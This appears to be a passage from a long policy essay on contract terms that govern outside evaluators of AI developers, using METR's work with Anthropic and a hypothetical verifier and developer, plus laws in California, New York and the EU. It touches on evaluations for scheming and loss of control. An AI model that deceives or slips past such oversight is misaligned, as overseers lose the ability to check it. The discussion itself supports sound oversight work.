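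Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods and findings and what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

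These replies are more informative than the promises. Anthropic has a point that a firm new to the field could misread a result, and a review might catch the mistake. But if Anthropic has the right to sign off on a report, it can also refuse to, and "while they learn" could last for years. Accenture seems to be one of the new firms, which is why the table marks it "probably". If so, Anthropic both pays Accenture and can hold back its reports. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

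OpenAI's reply depends on the word "large". An evaluator may be free to mention that OpenAI removed ten pages, but a tiny cut can also change how a reader sees the result. Petrel's finding that L-4 solved 33 of the 60 tasks would disappear if Larkfield deleted one number. METR's statements are more useful because they address whether the missing material mattered, whatever its length.

Stan also reports that Reuters saw a contract under which AI companies already let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent. This is hard to reconcile with the redaction rights developers had in all four of METR's engagements, so such terms may not be common.

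The companies also discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks, but staff could become less candid with an evaluator if a colleague was taking notes. Another idea was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The field is so small that this could leave some developers without an experienced evaluator.

### What the October terms allow

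METR's October agreement with Anthropic differs from OpenAI's June terms mainly in whether the company can veto what METR publishes. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work inside Anthropic and can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company.

This didn't yet apply to everything METR did for Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review METR published on 20 October, which covered the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

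Anthropic still has the right to redact, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes as authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR describes a broader right for its November work, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, under the approach METR published on 14 October, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

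A developer's broad right to redact non-public information could become a veto over the verifier's conclusions. If METR concludes that an unreleased model is dangerous, that conclusion is itself non-public information about the model until METR publishes it. The right to redact stays separate from a veto only if both sides accept that the developer can't redact conclusions. In the first test of this, in November, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely.

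The terms also allowed disagreement. In its 5 November review, METR stated that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, although Anthropic's public position was that they hadn't reached it. METR published this under the same redaction terms and described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. So a verifier could contradict a developer on a consequential point, while the developer was preparing to sell shares to the public, and still continue in its role.

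It is less clear whether METR could say so, or explain why, if the engagement ended early. METR finished its November assessment, so this has not been tested. Anthropic's announcement helps, because outsiders now know that METR is there and may notice if its reports stop. But METR had been working at Anthropic for nine weeks before the announcement, and few people would have known if either side had ended the engagement in September.

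### The November assessment

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the best test so far of what these terms allow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

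Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified, easily graded tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

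METR could publish all of this and disclose that most of its best evidence was missing. It reported that Anthropic had redacted that evidence as information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of potential research bottlenecks. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

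METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped one part of the assessment midway, which an older agreement might have kept secret. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but it had not reached any conclusion when Anthropic dropped the check. Because METR disclosed this, readers know that an outside check was planned and not completed, though they still don't know how Anthropic divides its computing power.

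### What a reader could still infer

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

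The public data are compatible with a speedup of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. METR had seen all the evidence, and its final judgment was still that 1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising. The hidden evidence therefore doesn't seem to have narrowed the answer very much, although the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from alternative calculations and the other from METR's overall judgment. The hidden evidence may have mattered more for other questions, such as how much of the speedup was due to AI or whether something would soon slow it down.

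Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, drew a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. This goes further than METR's statement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Evidence can be the most informative available without all pointing the same way. Readers who learn that important evidence was redacted may assume that it is alarming.

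Some of what Anthropic allowed METR to publish was new and useful. Mowshowitz thought the released models alone could support the argument that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR's chart also included scores for models that Anthropic had used internally but not released, and with those included he no longer thought the argument was tenable. Brinsa agrees that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

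The published figures also give readers a reason for doubt. When METR included models from every developer, the speedup was 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been understated or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. An outsider could use public benchmark results to look into both explanations.

According to Mowshowitz, one of the central conclusions is that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. This may be the most important point for anyone trying to predict the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Readers therefore have to decide how much to trust METR, which Brinsa quotes as saying that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

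Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Legislators could then check METR's judgment without the evidence becoming public, much as the SEC receives confidential reports from auditors about illegal acts.

### The developers' case for secrecy

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, a list of what works and what is holding Anthropic back would help its competitors move faster too. The categories METR listed fit this explanation, because knowing how much progress has come from better algorithms, or which step is the bottleneck, would help a rival decide where to invest.

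In a post that Brinsa cites from an Associated Press report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

Safety and commercial advantage are both reasons to make the same redactions, so it is hard to tell which one is behind them. Anthropic would want to keep its bottlenecks secret even if it had no worries about the pace of AI. Reuters notes that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings, which makes their secrets more valuable. One person with experience of these dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap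 with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. METR recorded Anthropic's stated reason without endorsing it.

METR accepts much of the case for secrecy, and wrote in June that developers are right to check outside reports for confidential details. Without a right to redact, Anthropic might never have shown METR the evidence behind the November assessment. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but was willing to accept them if they were necessary to get the report.

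Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators in August, had argued for the opposite priority six weeks before the assessment came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes in a personal capacity that verifiers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, as scientists do. Nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and she thinks companies' claims about it are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. A verdict without evidence is therefore worth little, because outsiders can't judge whether it is sensible or tell a rigorous verifier from a friendly one.

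Cotra also wants developers to learn from each other's safety work. They mostly learn from what is public, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Her position and Anthropic's are largely compatible, since she mainly wants details of how companies train and monitor their models to be safe, while Anthropic said it was removing details that would make other companies' models more capable. They conflict when the same evidence contains both kinds of detail, as with a measurement of how quickly AI is improving AI.

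The August report came much closer to her standard. She thinks anyone who reads it carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can, even though METR didn't share its prompts or code. OpenAI had less to protect because METR was describing what the agents had done, not how OpenAI had built them. Verifiers may find it easier to publish evidence about an accident than about a company's research, though the research may matter more.

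### How the need for access affects a verifier's judgment

A verifier's working relationships with AI companies, as well as its contracts, can limit what it says. METR wrote in its report on the pilot that its dependence on good relationships with the companies had influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment.

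Each of these decisions is reasonable by itself, since any careful author leaves out a weak claim that isn't relevant. But METR presumably had less reason to leave out a weak claim that was flattering, so the report could be slightly more favorable to the companies than the evidence was. One reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report contradicts that.

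By November METR was more willing to complain about redactions, though according to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that complaining could affect its future access to companies. This is some evidence that METR will speak up when it matters, but it doesn't show what METR would do if a developer threatened to end the relationship. An outsider would probably never hear of such a threat.

METR also disclosed a more personal conflict. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired by the company under review may be just as much of a problem for the public. Few people have the skills for this work, and AI companies can pay them far more than a nonprofit can.

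METR's rules for its staff are stricter than its contracts. It tells employees not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, except in official communications. They may repeat METR's published results or point out what a company's safety policy lacks. METR rules out sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to a certain ability, because a listener could work out what the employee had seen. New staff practice answering mock questions.

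This helps explain why Cotra, who hadn't seen the redacted material, could write so freely in November about Anthropic's threshold. A colleague who had seen it could have said much less, despite knowing far more. Readers may therefore hear most from people at a verifier who haven't seen the secret evidence.

### Petrel's 33 tasks under these terms

Petrel could have made very different statements about L-4 depending on which of these agreements it had signed. Suppose again that Petrel found the model solved 33 of the 60 tasks, which puts it over Larkfield's threshold.

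Under the terms OpenAI had in June, Larkfield could block Petrel from publishing its conclusion, because Petrel reached it from confidential transcripts. Petrel could publish a general post about the parts of its work that relied on public information. It could also describe Larkfield's legal rights, as METR did. A reader might guess that something was missing but could not tell what.

Under the terms METR had in November, Petrel could write that it believed L-4 had crossed the threshold, that Larkfield had removed evidence important to this conclusion, and that the evidence concerned how certain tasks were scored. It couldn't give the score. Larkfield could respond that Petrel had misjudged the 12 disputed tasks, and readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the tasks. Petrel's statement would still be open dissent, and it would probably be enough to make a regulator or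 a large customer ask for the score.

Under the pilot's terms, Larkfield could see the figure of 33 in Petrel's private report and then withdraw. Petrel could not then publish anything Larkfield had told it in confidence. If nobody had announced the engagement, readers wouldn't know that Petrel had been involved.

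## Writing terms under which a verifier's objection can be seen

Petrel and Larkfield could choose among several kinds of contract.

Under a *full veto*, Petrel can't publish anything about its work without Larkfield's approval. METR wrote its October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report under such a contract. In the review, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they expected different terms in future. Readers learned about the veto only because Anthropic chose not to use it.

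Under a *redaction* contract, Larkfield can remove non-public facts but not Petrel's conclusions, and Petrel can disclose that something was removed and whether it mattered. METR published its November reports on roughly these terms.

Under a *short review*, Larkfield has ten business days to ask Petrel to remove secrets on an agreed list, such as training methods. Petrel can then publish everything else, including the score.

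### One finding under three contracts

Petrel has again found that L-4 solved 33 of the 60 tasks, which puts it over the threshold. Suppose also that Petrel publicly vouched for Larkfield's grading software last spring, before it discovered the bug. Petrel could now resign and announce that it has left. It could make a noisy withdrawal by announcing that it no longer stands behind its statement about the software. Or it could dissent publicly by publishing its view that L-4 is over the threshold.

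| Contract | Signal | What the public learns | Secrets exposed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full veto | Resignation with notice | Nothing | None | Larkfield |
| Full veto | Noisy withdrawal | Nothing | None | Larkfield |
| Full veto | Open dissent | Nothing, unless Petrel breaks the contract | Whatever Petrel reveals in breach | Larkfield, or a court if Larkfield finds out in time |
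| Redaction | Resignation with notice | Petrel has left | Petrel was examining L-4 | Possibly Larkfield |
| Redaction | Noisy withdrawal | Petrel no longer vouches for the grading software | Something may be wrong with the software | Nobody, if the contract treats this as a conclusion |
| Redaction | Open dissent | Petrel thinks L-4 is over the threshold but can't publish its evidence | Which side of the threshold L-4 is on | Nobody |
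| Short review | Resignation with notice | Petrel has left, and why | The general reason | Nobody, after ten business days |
| Short review | Noisy withdrawal | Petrel no longer vouches for the software, because of a bug | The existence of the bug | Nobody, after ten business days |
| Short review | Open dissent | L-4 solved 33 tasks, and how Petrel scored the disputed 12 | The score and the bug, but not the tasks | Nobody, though Larkfield can remove secrets on the list |

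Under a full veto, it hardly matters which signal Petrel chooses.

Under the redaction contract, Petrel can publish its conclusion about L-4 more safely than it can announce its own resignation. Lawyers write redaction clauses with reports in mind, but a resignation isn't a conclusion about a model. Until it is announced, it is a non-public fact that Larkfield could try to redact. A contract can therefore give a verifier wide freedom to publish reports and still leave it unable to tell anyone that it has resigned.

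Petrel has little reason to make a noisy withdrawal under a short review, since it can explain what is wrong unless the reason is on the list of secrets. For example, if L-4 had exploited the bug with a hacking technique that criminals could copy, Petrel might prefer to disown its statement without saying why.

Petrel also has secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Larkfield would need to see Petrel's test questions to check a result it disputes. But once a developer has seen the questions, they could end up in its training data, and the test would no longer measure what a model can do on unfamiliar problems. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous to release.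 If a verifier with private tests dissents openly, it may therefore be unable to reuse any questions it publishes as evidence.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

In the earlier probability example, a departure told outsiders almost nothing if they didn't know that the verifier had been there. The contract could prevent this with an announcement at the start:

> The parties will publish a notice within five business days of signing. It will name the verifier, the claims it will examine, its level of access, who pays for the work and when the work should end.

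Stating the level of access could take only a few words. Charnock and colleagues propose a three-level scale. At AL1, the verifier can only put questions to the model and learns very little about how the developer built it. At AL3, it can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it and see comprehensive information about it. Readers who knew that Petrel had only AL1 access would expect less of its conclusion.

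The notice conflicts with METR's secrecy about whose unreleased models it is testing. Petrel could avoid most of this by naming a claim or a report instead of a model, for example "Larkfield's claims about automated research in 2026". Developers may not mind being named, since Anthropic announced its own evaluators in October and mentioned early talks with Hugging Face.

The most likely failure is that a developer refuses to hire a verifier on these terms. If its competitors had published their notices, readers would see that this developer had not. That is weak evidence of a problem, since the developer may have other reasons, but it is more than readers got from METR's pilot, which a company could have joined and left without the public knowing.

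Petrel also needs something it can always publish, whatever happens to the rest of its report:

> For each claim in the notice, the verifier may at any time publish one of four conclusions: supported, supported in part, not enough evidence, or contradicted. The developer may not edit, delay or veto the published conclusion.

On L-4, Petrel would publish "contradicted", which would reveal that the model had solved at least 30 tasks, but not the exact number or which ones. Larkfield would be wise to insist on fixing the claims in advance, because a series of such conclusions could reveal much more. There are only 61 possible scores, from 0 to 60, so honest answers to six well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify the exact one.

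Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach to the risk of scheming. The evaluators would confirm or refute the developer's safety claims and report the results publicly, as independent auditors do in other high-stakes industries. Cotra, who considers the companies' current claims too vague to check, would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses about the risk and find ways to test them.

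Her objection is strongest for a claim such as "L-4 is safe to deploy", on which Petrel might have to answer "not enough evidence" every time. It is weaker for Larkfield's claim, which includes a number. Fixed conclusions might encourage developers to make more numerical claims, but could also encourage them to offer only claims that are sure to pass. Readers could detect this if the notice listed trivial claims and left out the ones that determine which safeguards a model gets.

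Petrel could also raise a false alarm. For example, it might have given L-4 more time on the 12 disputed tasks than Larkfield's rules allow. Larkfield would then be free to publish the rules and the transcripts, and outsiders could see the mistake. A developer that complained that the verifier's conclusion was wrong but released nothing would be less convincing, unless the evidence really was dangerous to publish.

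### Terms for the end of the engagement

The rules on company auditors suggest a clause like this:

> When the engagement ends for any reason, including expiry, the developer will publish a notice within four business days. The notice will state who ended the engagement, whether the verifier had finished, and which reason on the agreed list applies. The verifier may publish a reply. If the developer publishes nothing, the verifier may publish its own notice.

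The agreed list could have five reasons: the work was complete, the verifier had too little time or access, the verifier had made a finding that the developer had not resolved, the verifier no longer trusted the developer's information, or the reason had nothing to do with the model. If Larkfield chose "the work was complete" and Petrel thought the correct reason was the unresolved finding, Petrel could say so in its reply without revealing the score.

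A developer that expects a bad conclusion may dismiss the verifier before it reaches one. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges quotes Anthropic's chief executive comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic could end METR's access.

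A contract can't prevent Larkfield from dismissing Petrel, but it can make a suspicious dismissal easier to recognize. If the notice had to include the date of Petrel's last draft finding, it would show that Larkfield received the finding on 2 June and dismissed Petrel on 4 June. The clause also covers expiry because Larkfield could otherwise avoid giving notice by restricting Petrel's access and letting the contract run out.

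The two sides might also agree on vague wording. Petrel could accept "work complete" in exchange for a contract to work on Larkfield's next model. Readers would have reason to be suspicious if the notice said the work was complete but Petrel had published no conclusion.

For a noisy withdrawal, the contract needs to let Petrel take back what it has said:

> The verifier may state that it no longer stands behind an earlier public statement, identified by its date and the model version it concerned. It need not give a reason. The developer will stop citing the statement within two business days.

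The last sentence matters because Larkfield might otherwise keep quoting Petrel's praise of the grading software in sales material.

The terms refer to a version because developers can have several versions of the same model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has an incentive to obscure which one it is offering for evaluation, since a version that does well in safety tests may be less useful to customers. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would reveal nothing about how the model works but would let outsiders check that the tested and released versions were the same. Petrel could then disown a statement about one version of L-4 without casting doubt on the rest of Larkfield's models.

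A false alarm is especially likely with disaffirmance because the verifier gives no reason. If Larkfield only replaced its grading software, Petrel might disown its old statement as out of date, and customers might conclude that L-4 was dangerous. Petrel could limit the harm by promising to say within 30 days whether it would issue a new statement. If a new statement with the same conclusion usually followed, readers would learn to worry less about Petrel's disaffirmances.

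Larkfield will probably need another verifier after Petrel leaves, which raises the danger that it will look for a more lenient one. Petrel could ask for this clause:

> If the verifier leaves before finishing, the developer will keep the tested version and all test records for twelve months. It will give any successor the same access and allow the departing verifier to answer the successor's questions.

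Charnock and colleagues note that verifiers need continued access to the same model, even after a newer one replaces it, to repeat each other's tests. Without a clause guaranteeing this access, Petrel's successor might receive only the newer L-5, and a good result for L-5 would neither confirm nor refute what Petrel found. Petrel should also be able to give its private test questions directly to its successor, so that Larkfield doesn't see them.

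Outsiders could most easily detect a more lenient successor if both verifiers had to give a conclusion on the same claim about the same version. If Petrel says "contradicted" and the successor says "supported", at least one of them is wrong, and outsiders can ask whether the successor reran the 12 disputed tasks or just accepted Larkfield's count. The disagreement would be easier to settle if both had published their evidence, as Cotra recommends.

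Lenient verifiers may be hard to avoid in such a small field. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges thinks personal ties are also a problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects that METR would have to recuse itself under the same standard. A contract could require both Petrel and its successor to disclose such ties in their opening notices, but banning the ties outright might leave few qualified people.

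### Terms for secrets that can't be published

Some of Petrel's evidence may be too dangerous for the public but important for a government to see. Whistleblower law mostly protects individuals, so an organization needs its own permission:

> Nothing in this agreement stops the verifier or its staff from giving a named public authority, in confidence, any information about a serious safety concern. They need not tell the developer.

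If the terms named the authority in advance, Petrel would not have to work out during a dispute whether to approach the state attorney general, a federal agency or both. Larkfield could also check beforehand that the authority can store secrets safely.

Larkfield would worry most about leaks, and two recent incidents at a verifier show that this is a reasonable concern. METR (2026) reported in *Update on Security at METR* that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

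Each extra copy of a secret gives attackers another place to look, and an authority might have weaker security than either company. Public records laws could also make a verifier's report public. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports and protected employees' reports from the state's public records law, but a verifier's report may not count as either.

A leak to a newspaper would be obvious, but Larkfield might never find out if a rival quietly used its training methods. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails, among other safeguards. These record who opened which file, and would help show whether a leak came from Petrel, the authority or Larkfield itself.

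The developer also needs some time to check a report for secrets, but the contract should limit how long it can take:

> The developer has ten business days to ask the verifier to remove information on the agreed list. After that, the verifier may publish. If the two disagree about a removal, a referee they have both accepted decides within five business days.

Larkfield could still take advantage of the review period by releasing L-4 on the second day, so Petrel's one-word conclusion shouldn't have to wait for the review. Larkfield might also push for a very broad list. If the list covered "any non-public information", the short review would in effect be a redaction contract.

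Including dates in the report would make a stalling developer easy to spot. Petrel could add them to a redaction statement like the one in METR's pilot report: "We sent Larkfield the draft on 1 June and received its requests on 12 June. Larkfield removed important information about how its software scored 12 tasks." Readers could then judge for themselves whether a developer that took ten days over a two-page summary, or went to the referee over every paragraph, was stalling.

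Larkfield's reviewers might also make the opposite mistake and, in their hurry, overlook a detail that a competitor could use to piece together something valuable. Ten business days seems reasonable for a short report but tight for a long one, so the parties could set a longer limit for the evidence and keep a very short one for the main findings.

### A statement that stops

If Petrel feared that Larkfield would block even a warning the contract allowed, it could publish a statement every month for as long as it was true: "Petrel is still examining Larkfield's claims and has no serious objection that it cannot publish." If it did have such an objection, it would stop publishing the statement, and readers would take its absence as a warning.

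Internet companies have used the same device, known as a warrant canary, to get around the secrecy of government orders. A company regularly states that it has received no secret order, and stops making the statement if it receives one.

Riseup, an email provider used by activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, and many of its users feared something much worse than what had happened. In February 2017 Riseup revealed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants concerning an extortion ring and a ransomware operation. It explained that it had written its canary so broadly that even a minor event could look like a major one.

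Petrel's statement would have the same weakness if it covered everything that could go wrong. Petrel might do better with two narrow statements, one about its access and one about its findings, so that readers could tell which had stopped.

Verifiers would also have to be very punctual. Suppose they publish a monthly statement for each of 100 engagements, or 1,200 statements a year, and are late with one in 50 by accident. That makes 24 accidental gaps. If they also withhold one statement in each of five engagements because of a serious objection, 24 of the 29 gaps, or 83 percent, will be false alarms. If reminders and a few days' grace reduced the accidents to one in 500, there would be only two or three, and most gaps would reflect real objections.

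Many confidentiality agreements forbid a verifier from revealing information "directly or indirectly", and a court could decide that Petrel had done so by setting up a statement and then stopping it. Petrel couldn't safely keep publishing the statement either, because that would mislead the public.

Defenders of warrant canaries argue that although the US government may be able to order a company to keep quiet, the First Amendment stops it from forcing the company to lie. American courts haven't settled the question. The argument would help Petrel less, because the First Amendment mainly restrains the government and Petrel agreed to its contract with Larkfield voluntarily. Some governments have closed the loophole. For example, a 2015 Australian law forbids people to disclose whether certain warrants for journalists' data exist *or don't exist*.

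Larkfield could remove most of the doubt by agreeing to the device at the start:

> The verifier may publish the attached statement each month and may stop at any time without giving a reason. Stopping does not breach this agreement.

A developer that would accept a monthly statement might also accept a plain notice of withdrawal, which is clearer. But the monthly statement may be easier to agree to, because it is good publicity for Larkfield unless something goes wrong. It also doesn't depend on Larkfield's cooperation when Larkfield has the most reason to refuse.

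If Larkfield dismissed Petrel, however, the statements would stop even if Petrel had no objection, so readers would still need the notice of ending to know why they had stopped. Somebody also has to check that the statements are still appearing. A journalist may report a resignation, but few people will notice that a page they have never visited is three weeks out of date.

### What California, New York and the EU require

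Larkfield might have to disclose some of this by law even if its contract with Petrel said nothing.

SB 53 comes closest in the United States. When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish a report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would threaten public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

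If Petrel resigned before the release, Larkfield would have to mention its involvement in some form, and would risk a penalty for a false statement if it claimed that Petrel had finished the work. But it could probably write only that "an external evaluator examined parts of our assessment" without penalty, because SB 53 doesn't clearly require it to name Petrel, or to explain that Petrel left and why. If Petrel resigned after the release, Larkfield wouldn't have to announce the resignation. California could close much of this gap by requiring developers to disclose whether any evaluator had left before finishing, and to update the report if one left later.

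New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53 in what developers must publish. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days for most incidents. A verifier's resignation isn't a safety incident under either law. If Petrel resigned because it had discovered a safety incident, Larkfield would have to report the incident but not the resignation.

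The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. A company is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The company must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must include any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why the company chose those evaluators or why it used none.

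A European official would therefore know that an attestation should exist, which the reader of an American system card would not. But if Petrel left before writing anything, Larkfield would have no report of Petrel's to include. If Larkfield hired a more lenient firm, it would have to justify that choice but not explain Petrel's departure. Petrel's finding could still come out, because a company must update its report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. The AI Office can also demand documents from developers, but it would have to know or guess that there was something to ask about, and the public would see a summary at most.

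### What Washington has agreed and proposed

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of these people.

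The fourth layer would help Petrel by letting it report to directors who have a duty to see that the company fixes the problem. A Larkfield manager couldn't easily keep a score of 33 from them. But the accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. As Mascellino describes it, none of its four layers involves telling the public that an auditor has left.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Basu calls the reference to legislation vague, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive described the accord as only "a start". The companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December, so their lawyers are presumably negotiating contracts now. The companies could add a notice of ending to those contracts without waiting for Congress.

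The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has been before Congress since September 2025. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites it alongside SB 53 and the EU code as evidence that lawmakers have begun to take loss of control seriously. The bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program before deploying their most advanced models. Larkfield couldn't dismiss the Energy Department, so it would lose the most obvious way to avoid a bad conclusion. But the bill focuses on the government's own program, so Larkfield could probably still part silently with a private verifier such as Petrel.

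Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would let evaluators work without a license and would override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would make the wording on state laws more precise. It is unclear whether the bill would require developers to announce an evaluator's departure. If it replaced SB 53's reporting rules with weaker ones, readers could know less about outside evaluators than they do today.

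### Licenses and professional standards

Other proposals would regulate the verifiers. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers with a certificate some protection from lawsuits. A verifier under such a system would have a powerful way to object, because a developer that lost its certificate would lose that protection too. The loss would probably become public the first time someone sued. But a developer that was refused a certificate might never have to mention it, and could apply to a more lenient body. The state would need to compare the bodies' refusal rates and be willing to withdraw its approval from one that almost never refused.

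SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, took the more familiar approach of requiring an annual audit, so people would at least have noticed if a developer's audit report failed to appear.

Verifiers could also set rules for themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the system properly. They suggest that shared standards would reduce the time developers and verifiers spend negotiating terms. Anthropic has conceded that embedded evaluators still have no reporting standards, a gap that a notice of ending could fill.

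If Petrel insists on a clause letting it announce its departure, Larkfield can hire a verifier that doesn't. A professional standard would have no legal force, but it could prevent this. If every qualified verifier refused to start work without the clause, Larkfield would have to accept it or explain why nobody had checked its claims.
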